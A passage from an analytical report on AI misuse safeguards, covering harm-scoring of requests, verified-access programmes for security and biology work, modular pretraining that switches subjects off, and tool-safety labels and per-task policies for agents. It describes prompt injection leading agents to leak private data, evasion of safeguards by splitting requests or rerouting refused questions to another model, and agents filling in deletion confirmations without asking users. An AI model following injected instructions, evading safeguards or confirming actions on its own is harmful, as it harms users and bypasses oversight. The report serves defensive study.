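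| Offensive Risk | The harm if the user means to attack | Moderate, since stolen passwords can lead to further break-ins and large losses |
| Technical Complexity | The expertise in the model's answer | Low to moderate, since these are standard cloud operations |
| Defensive Benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Limited, except perhaps in a rare audit or investigation |
| Expected Frequency for Legitimate Users | How often defenders ask for this | Low, since defenders seldom collect passwords and then clear the logs |

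The first and third dimensions together indicate how much the answer raises an attacker's chance of success. A model that does most of a difficult job raises it a lot, but if the job is easy, the attacker could have managed with a search engine, so the answer adds little risk. Complexity is also a reason to answer, because a difficult answer helps defenders who lack the expertise to work it out.

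Linder and colleagues assess harm one answer at a time, since a few attacks cause most of the damage, but add up the benefit over everyone who might ask. Their framework doesn't set a threshold for refusing a request. Given these scores, most companies would probably refuse, but one that cared mainly about marginal risk could allow the request because of the low complexity.

The framework distinguishes between requests that a topic filter on "code scanning" would treat alike. Asking a model to check a private program for typing errors contributes nothing to an attack. Checking it for common security flaws contributes a little, and writing code to exploit those flaws contributes much more. If the user also wants the model to find vulnerable targets online and attack them, the model is carrying out nearly the whole attack.

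The scores are expert judgements, and Linder and colleagues don't present them as objective measurements. They also acknowledge that an attacker can divide a job into small requests that each score low. In one example from Anthropic's September report, a group in Yemen developing software for guided rockets spread its work over many sessions, and the safeguards stopped many but not all of its requests. In another, a Russian buyer of restricted goods asked for price enquiries, tender documents and lists of suppliers, none of which looked unusual alone. Catching such people requires looking at an account's activity over weeks.

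Even a perfect score for a request's content would not show whether the user has permission. A company's investigator and a thief who has stolen the company's login details could send identical requests. Linder and colleagues are right that a claim of permission proves nothing, so the evidence has to come from outside the conversation.

### Verified security workers

When Anthropic introduced its stricter safeguards in May 2025, it let some customers use models without the classifiers' restrictions. During 2026, AI companies turned such exemptions into programmes with an application process and different levels of access.

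Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* describes OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme as a shift from restricting what models can do towards checking who uses them. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, while Anthropic was giving Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) uses an example to show how the access levels differ. A user wants code that exploits a known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Defenders use such code to check that a repair has worked. The user then wants to try it on a live server.

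| Level in May 2026 | Meant for | Response in OpenAI's example |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | General users | Refuses to write the exploit, and offers safer help such as a check for affected versions |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Verified defenders | Writes the exploit and a vulnerable practice server, but won't attack a live one |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Approved partners who test systems by attacking them | Builds the attack on the live server and tries it out on the practice server |

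OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber, the top-level model, mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every security test. The underlying ability is therefore roughly the same across levels, and the label "safe" or "dangerous" applies to the combination of user and task. Verified defenders at the middle level still can't get help with stealing passwords, deploying malware or breaking into other people's systems.

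The request to attack a live server contained only the server's address and no evidence that the user was allowed to access it. At this level OpenAI relies on stronger vetting, limits on approved uses and monitoring for misuse. It expects to widen access as it gets better at confirming who the users are, what systems they are targeting and whether the owners have given permission. The owner's permission also separates legal from illegal exports under the American rules on intrusion software.

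Anthropic has a similar Cyber Verification Program. At first it loosened the safeguards on the weaker Opus and Sonnet models for approved defenders, and by December it also covered Mythos 5.2.

Anthropic also offers the stronger model inside a narrower product. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, business customers can have it scan their code for vulnerabilities and suggest repairs, which a person then reviews. Customers get much of the benefit but can't give the model whatever instructions they like. Someone who scanned stolen code might still learn where its weaknesses are, but would have to turn them into an attack without the product's help.

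### Verified life scientists

Biologists had to wait longer. In August, Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists around the world, but limited those working in biology and chemistry to Opus models. It was also setting up a scheme with the US government to let life scientists use Mythos models for research, and had enrolled the first participants.

This became the Life Sciences Verification Program. Members use a Mythos model with biology safeguards suited to professional research. All its other safeguards stay on, so a verified virologist gets no extra help with hacking. By December the programme offered Mythos 5.2.

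The scheme resembles the customer checks that DNA companies make, but a DNA company knows which sequence it is about to ship. Anthropic approves a person or organisation for months of questions that nobody has thought of yet, and the research may change direction in that time. Anthropic therefore still has to monitor what approved users do.

There is little evidence yet on how well any of these schemes choose their members. OpenAI's figure of thousands of individuals was the number it planned to admit, and Anthropic's announcements of its life science scheme mention "first participants" without a number. To compare a scheme with a ban, one would want to know how many honest applicants it turned away and how many members it later expelled for misuse. The companies could publish both figures without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

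### A model with removable subjects

Request filters and identity checks on users leave the dangerous knowledge inside the model, where a jailbreak may reach it. Filtering the training data, as in *Deep Ignorance*, avoids this but takes the knowledge away from every user. A developer could train several models on different data and give each user the one they are approved to use, at several times the cost.

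Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose a way to get the same result from a single training run. They call their method GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. A standard language model consists of layers, and each layer contains a block of parameters that transforms the information passing through it. GRAM keeps this block as the core and adds a small module beside it for each sensitive subject. The output of the layer is

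h_out = E_core(h_in) + Σ m·E(h_in)

Here h_in is the input, each E is the calculation that one block or module performs, and the sum runs over the subject modules. The switch m is 1 if the developer turns a module on and 0 if not.

The developer has to label the training text by subject. Training then works like this:

- On virology text, the core and the virology module work together. Training always adjusts the virology module, but adjusts the core only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). More frequent adjustment would make the model better at virology but let more of it leak into the core.
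- On ordinary text, training always adjusts the core. Now and then it also switches on a random module, so that the core learns to work well with or without one.

Most of what the model learns about virology is stored in one module. A company could serve the complete model to an approved laboratory and switch that module off for everyone else. With four modules that can each be on or off, one model has 16 possible combinations of subjects.

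#### How well the subjects separate

Roland and colleagues measure what a model knows about a subject by comparing it with an ordinary model trained on everything. A score of 0.6 means the model predicts text on the subject as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training.

Researchers first trained a small model on children's stories and treated four story topics as sensitive. When a topic's module was on, the model scored 0.95 on that topic, against 0.96 for separate models trained on filtered data. On one topic, the model scored 0.61 with the module off, against 0.65 with filtering. A model that has never seen a story about deadlines can still predict much of one, because it knows English and has read other stories.

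A more realistic experiment trained a model with 800 million parameters on about 16 billion tokens of general text. The model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. It did nearly as well on general text as the ordinary model, and matched the separately filtered models at both keeping and removing subjects. Further training was less effective at restoring a missing subject in this model than in models from which someone had tried to erase the subject after training.

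GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The larger the model, the further it fell behind an ordinary model on a removed subject. Supporting five combinations took a fifth as much compute as training five filtered models.

These results are promising, but 5 billion parameters is small for a language model in 2026. The tests measured how well a model predicted text rather than whether it could help someone make a pathogen. The simulated attacker was also weak, with only about half a million tokens to train on, whereas the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood training on 300 million. Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with much more data or computing power to recover part of a removed subject, as can also happen with filtered models.

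Cybersecurity may be the hardest subject to separate, because the module in the experiment was trained on research papers, while the programming skill hacking requires belongs in the core. With modules, a whole subject also still gets one label. The virology module would give a vaccine designer and a weapons maker the same help, so somebody has to decide who can use the module.

### Identity and purpose

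Verifying users' identities does not show what they intend to do. Anthropic's September report described five cases in which its models had helped, or nearly helped, with research that could support biological weapons. The users were working scientists, and the company did not claim that they meant harm. One spent weeks planning bird flu experiments at what appeared to be a credible institution. Two others were redesigning toxins, mostly for medical uses. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company shut the work down because it could not tell whether the research was legitimate.

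Anthropic concluded that classifiers cannot reliably detect intent in technical subjects, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biology help is through programmes for trusted users. The first conclusion is convincing, but the second needs more support, because most of the thousands of researchers who worked on biological weapons in the Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme could presumably have produced a genuine staff card. Most of them did not even know the purpose of their work, believing it was basic or defensive research.

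An access programme can add context about a request. Anthropic grew suspicious of one application, for research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity, partly because civilian scientists were to carry out the work at a military institute. With an application form, the company would learn such facts before granting access. It would also have someone to hold responsible, and could withdraw access if the research changed.

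Affiliation is still a crude guide. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. In all five suspicious cases, users had evaded the company's regional restrictions. At least two of the bans were for that evasion, so Anthropic did not have to prove what the toxins were for. The decision would have been much harder if a scientist in a permitted country had been working on the same project.

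Anthropic's classifiers limited the bird flu researcher to the company's weakest models, which mostly helped with clerical tasks, data analysis and planning. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic's filter worked, but the operator of the platform that the virologists used reprogrammed it to send refused questions to a competitor's more permissive model.

### Stolen and resold accounts

Approval is given to an account, but people other than the approved user can end up using it. In another of Anthropic's cases, criminals stole a company's API key, the code that lets its software use an AI model, and spent about three weeks using it to attack other organisations. The orthopoxvirus application came from a reseller that served more than a dozen unrelated customers through one account. After Anthropic banned the chikungunya platform's accounts, the operator returned within days and, within weeks,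 was using subscriptions registered to new identities.

A trusted account is more useful to steal than an ordinary one because it has fewer filters. Since 1 June OpenAI has required individuals who use its most permissive security models to turn on phishing-resistant login protection. Organisations can instead confirm that their own login systems have it. This should prevent many password thefts, but an API key copied from a supplier's computer works without anyone logging in. OpenAI then has to detect the theft from unusual activity on the account.

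Only one case of misuse in Anthropic's report, a case of distillation, involved Fable or Mythos models. This is mildly encouraging, but the report includes only misuse that Anthropic detected. It covers December 2025 to August 2026, and the public had Fable 5 for only about two of those months.

### Monitoring and privacy

To monitor accounts, a provider has to keep what customers write. Anthropic stores requests to its Mythos models, and the answers, for 30 days by default. The consultancy Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* links this to the government's voluntary scheme for seeing new models before release, and warns that safety monitoring is now close to "potential government visibility". The link is speculative, because that scheme concerns models, not customers' messages. Still, a hospital or a law firm has good reason not to want another company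 to store a month of its work.

Privacy has a price too. The chikungunya platform sent its traffic through a service that kept no data, which hid the content from Anthropic.

Anthropic's answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system it developed with more than 100 customers. Messages stay in storage the customer controls, where automated checks run on them, and by default the customer's own staff review anything suspicious. In December the company was still introducing the system, and it let eligible members of its cyber programme with existing zero-data-retention agreements continue without it. The design suits a bank worried about a dishonest employee, but it would work much less well against a front company, because the reviewers would work for the people under suspicion.

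### Small and foreign institutions

Verification favours organisations that are easy to verify. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic was extending Mythos access to organisations that protect critical infrastructure and meet strict security requirements. A large electricity company can meet both conditions. A rural hospital may be just as critical but have no staff to complete the application, and the weak security that makes it need help could also disqualify it. When Mythos 5.1 launched in September, it was available only to a set of American organisations, so a foreign laboratory could not qualify however carefully it ran its research.

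Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help to decide which defenders get the best tools. Security firms compete with one another, so approval has commercial value as well as security value. Fouad Matin, a researcher at OpenAI, told Axios that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, and the company presents its wider programme as the alternative to doing so. But OpenAI also began by giving its permissive model only to vetted firms, organisations and researchers, and even a programme with thousands of members has to refuse some applicants.

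Anthropic has responded by widening access in steps. Before it released Fable 5, it had added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards robust enough for a general release of such abilities. It has since promised $35 million in credits to help secure open-source software, whose maintainers are often volunteers. It is also working with the US government to give more foreign partners access to Mythos.

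*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes three levels of access, with conditions set by public bodies such as national AI safety institutes instead of by AI companies. Anyone could use modest models for learning, even anonymously. Researchers and businesses would have to identify themselves to use stronger models. Only vetted organisations could use the most capable ones, and everything they did would be recorded. Stating a harmless purpose would never move a powerful model to a lower level.

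Having a public body decide who gets access would deal with the complaint that AI companies choose their customers' competitors, and rejected applicants might be able to appeal. Foreign laboratories would benefit less. The US government already has a say in who gets Mythos, and a laboratory in Nairobi or Jakarta would still need an American company, and probably an American agency, to accept checks made by the laboratory's own country.

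## Safety labels on the tools of AI agents

If a laboratory lets a strong model search its records, email collaborators or order supplies, someone has to decide which of those actions the model may take without approval.

An AI agent is a language model set up to use tools, which are functions that fetch information or change something outside the model. The model chooses a tool and fills in its arguments, such as the recipient, subject and text of an email. A controlling program runs the tool and returns the result, and the model then chooses its next step. This repeats until the model treats the task as finished.

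Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to other software. A server offers the tools. A host, the application the user sees, runs the model and passes its requests to the server.

### Read-only and destructive tools

An MCP server can attach four safety labels to each tool. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) call these labels hints, and chose cautious defaults for tools that lack them:

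| Label | Question it answers | Default |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Does the tool leave everything as it was? | No |
| destructiveHint | Could it destroy something, as opposed to only adding? | Yes |
| idempotentHint | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No |
| openWorldHint | Does it deal with outside people or systems? | Yes |

A host might run a tool labelled read-only without asking the user and show a warning before running one labelled destructive. But the server's author writes the labels, and a dishonest author can label a tool "read-only" when it deletes files. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), therefore requires hosts to treat the labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how a host could use a label it couldn't trust. The maintainers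 left that to each host, and most hosts trust any server the user has installed.

Many servers provide no safety labels. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) reports on 400 locally run servers drawn at random from the official registry, of which 195 could be started. Those 195 servers offered 2,766 tools, and 58.8% of the tools had no safety labels. On each server, either all the tools had labels or none did.

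Most hosts ignore the labels. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 41 popular open-source hosts, 25 of them applications and 16 of them kits for building agents. By default, 32 of the hosts never asked the user to approve an ordinary tool call, although the specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse one. In 39 of the 41, marking a tool "destructive" made no difference, because the host either asked for approval with or without the label or never asked at all.

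Yao and colleagues then paired a sample of destructive tools with the 25 applications. In 60.7% of the pairs, the application could call the tool without a person's approval. If every application required approval for any tool not labelled read-only or non-destructive, that share would fall to 5.4%, and the remaining cases would involve destructive tools mislabelled as safe.

The change would also produce many needless prompts. For tools that the researchers' software had wrongly flagged as destructive, the share of pairs in which the user gets a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. People who see that many prompts may start approving everything. Server authors could remove many of these prompts by labelling their harmless tools as such, though a dishonest author would then gain more from a false label.

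### One email tool, two emails

An email tool has the same labels whether an agent uses it to send a user the summary they requested of the day's meetings or to send the user's private files to a stranger.

Even an honest author could fairly label this email tool "non-destructive", because the protocol contrasts destructive changes with additive ones and an email only adds a message. Yao and colleagues, however, count sending messages as destructive because nobody can take them back. A host that skipped approval for "non-destructive" tools would send the private files without asking.

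The danger depends on several things that can change while the tool stays the same:

| What changes | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | The summary goes to the user | The same summary goes to a stranger |
| Data | A stranger receives the office's opening hours | A stranger receives private files |
| Source of the instruction | The user asks the agent to forward security reports to a colleague | The colleague's email asks for them, but the user only wanted the inbox sorted |
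| Other tools | The agent can send email but can't open files | The agent can also search the user's files |

A host can read the recipient and text of an email before it is sent. Checking the recipient against a list of contacts is easy, but judging whether the text is confidential is harder. The tool call doesn't show who wanted the email sent, and the agent may be wrong about this, because language models follow instructions they find in text and can't reliably tell the user's instructions from ones that someone else has put in an email or a web page. Banning all instructions from incoming mail would not work, because a user may reasonably tell an agent to do whatever the manager's email asks.

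### Tools that are dangerous together

The software developer Simon Willison describes a "lethal trifecta" of abilities: reading private data, reading content from untrusted sources, and communicating with the outside world. An agent with all three can read a stranger's instruction in untrusted content and follow it by retrieving private data and sending it out.

Two ordinary email tools can together create a risk that neither creates alone. One searches the inbox and returns both private messages and text from strangers but can't send anything, while the other sends email but can't read the inbox. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers conclude that the search tool "isn't safe or dangerous on its own" and that the risk depends on the whole session, since users often combine tools from several servers.

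Vetting tools one at a time misses some dangers. *ToolGuardian* (2026) gives the example of a tool that reads database records and another that updates projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Both pass vetting because neither can both read sensitive data and send it outside. The paper's system intervenes only when an agent reads a record and then tries to post an update.

A combination of tools can break an organisation's rules even when no data leaves the organisation. In an example from *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026), a database tool handles confidential records and a planning tool has only the weaker controls required for internal information. Each tool works properly alone, but if the agent passes the records to the planning tool, that tool processes them without the controls that confidential data requires.

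*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) found a similar pattern in skills, which are packaged abilities that users add to an agent. Skills that almost never led to harm on their own often did when combined, at rates that varied widely between models. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) therefore proposes assessing all of a user's installed skills together. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed in 2024 that the problem also applies to whole models, since people can misuse a combination of models even when each is safe by itself.

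Nobody could label every combination of tools in advance, because an agent with 600 tools has 179,700 possible pairs, before counting longer sequences or the order of steps. Labelling each tool for the three abilities in Willison's list would take only 1,800 judgements, and a host could then work out when a session has all three. Several proposals for new MCP labels would provide this kind of information.

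But a rule that banned the combination outright would ban most email assistants, which have to read private mail, including mail from strangers, and send replies. To allow these assistants and still stop the theft, the rule has to depend on what the user asked for.

### Permissions written for one task

Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, propose writing a new policy for every request. Their system, Conseca, works like this:

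1. The user makes a request. A language model receives it together with the tools' documentation and some information the developer trusts, such as the user's contacts and folder names.
2. This model writes a policy that lists which tools the agent may use, what arguments it may give them, and why.
3. The agent starts work. Before each action, ordinary code checks the proposed call against the policy.
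4. If the policy forbids the call, the agent gets the reason and can try something else.

The model that writes the policy never receives incoming emails or file contents, so a stranger can't use them to influence it. The code that checks the tool calls doesn't interpret language.

In one example, Alice asks the agent to find unread work emails and answer any urgent ones. The policy forbids deleting email and allows the agent to send it only from Alice, to work addresses, and with "urgent" in the subject line. This is much more precise than a label, but it would still block a reply headed "Re: server down" and would let the agent send a colleague something confidential under the heading "urgent".

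Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 office tasks, such as backing up important files, and ran each five times:

| Policy | Average tasks completed, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 14.0 |
| Fixed rule against deletion only | 12.2 |
| Conseca | 12.0 |
| Fixed rule against any change | 0 |

The zero was inevitable because every task required changing something. Conseca is more fairly compared with the rule against deletion, which allowed about as much useful work but gave less protection. The researchers planted an email from an employee asking for all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to be forwarded. The rule against deletion didn't block the forwarding, but Conseca did, except when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. One planted email is a limited test of security, and the researchers call their results preliminary.

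#### Policies that remember earlier steps

Conseca checks each action separately, which doesn't work well for a request like "refund the person who sent me money last week", because the model doesn't know who that person is when it writes the policy. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, including Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2026) lets a policy refer to what the agent has already done and found. For the refund, the agent must first list the recent transactions. It can then send money only to someone who paid the user in the past week, and only the amount that person paid.

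Sometimes the actions a request requires can't be known at the start. If a user asks the agent to do everything on an online to-do list, Sapien first permits the agent only to open the list, then writes a policy for the tasks on it. Anyone who can edit the list can therefore influence that policy, though the user chose to have the agent follow the list.

Tiffany and colleagues compared Sapien with a simpler policy that only lists the tools an agent may use for the task. They used two sets of simulated tasks, AgentDojo for short tasks and Toolathlon for longer ones. They assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent completely, and checked whether the policy still left any way to achieve the attacker's goal.

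| Measure | No policy | List of tools for the task | Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 949 AgentDojo attacks ruled out | 0% | 83–87% | 93–95% |
| Share of 212 Toolathlon attacks ruled out | 0% | 32% | 65% |
| Average time per Toolathlon task | 548 seconds | 577 seconds | 679 seconds |

The list of tools did much worse on Toolathlon because the attacks there used the same tools as the user's task. If an agent needs to write a file, the list has to permit writing, which also lets the agent write something false in the file. Sapien can limit which file the agent writes to, but code usually can't tell whether the contents are what the user wanted. Such attacks made up more than 80% of those Sapien missed in both sets. Sapien can ask another AI model a yes-or-no question about the contents, but the researchers assumed that an attacker could fool that model too.

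Sapien had little effect on how many tasks agents completed for honest users. On AgentDojo, agents with Sapien completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than agents with no policy, depending on the model, and on Toolathlon their success rate was within 4% of the rate without a policy. Some failures came from policies that were too literal, such as one that required "London Luxury Hotel" when the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". On Toolathlon, agents recovered from 84% of blocked actions within one retry. On AgentDojo, they followed only 31% of blocked calls with a permitted one, often because the blocked action was the only way to do the task.

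Policies learned from examples can fail badly on unfamiliar tasks. In one test in *ActGov* (2026), an agent completed 76.7% of its tasks with no defence, 60% with a policy learned from similar tasks, and 10% with a policy learned from a different set of tasks.

### The case for fixed labels

Fixed labels are easier to review than policies generated for each request. A company whose agent has 30 tools can examine 30 labels once, and its staff can learn which actions always need approval. If the agent handles 1,000 requests a day, Conseca writes 1,000 policies, with reasons for each. Few people would read them all, and Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that such policies are "less auditable".

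If code outside the model enforces the label, a misled model can't bypass it. Some servers offer much weaker protection, because they ask for a confirmation that the model can supply itself. Yao and colleagues ran 160 tests in which a user asked an agent to delete a note from such a server, and in 135 of them the model filled in the confirmation on its first attempt without asking the user. Conseca and Sapien also enforce their policies with code, so a fixed label has a smaller advantage over them, which is that it doesn't depend on a model having understood the request.

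Fixed labels also work better for very general tools. Code can check the recipient and amount of a payment, but it can't easily predict what a long program will do. Tiffany and colleagues themselves banned one such tool, which runs any Python program, in all their Toolathlon tests. The ban affected only a handful of tasks, so it prevented few good uses.

Rules fixed in advance can be more precise than one label per tool. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) describes policies in which developers write different rules for the same function, depending on what the user wants. *NOMOS* (2026) turns an organisation's written policy into automatic checks on tool calls. On simulated banking tasks, 44–47% of attacks succeeded without the checks. With them, none of the attacks that the test counted led to a harmful action, but attacks outside that count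 still diverted some payments to people the user had paid before. In another set of tasks, the written policy did not forbid emailing a user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named, and an agent did so.

A label also needs something to enforce it. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers recommend network controls or sandboxing (running the tool in a sealed-off environment) when users need a guarantee that a tool can't leak data. The simplest measure is not to give the agent the tool. GitHub's MCP server has a read-only mode, which about 17% of users turn on.

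Tsai and Bagdasarian expect developers to combine generated policies with rules written by experts, and to ask the user before high-risk actions such as unlocking a door. A fixed approval step also helps with mistakes that a task-based policy can't catch. If a user asks an agent to delete the wrong file, the deletion matches the request, so Sapien has no basis for blocking it. Requiring approval for every deletion gives the user another chance to notice the mistake.
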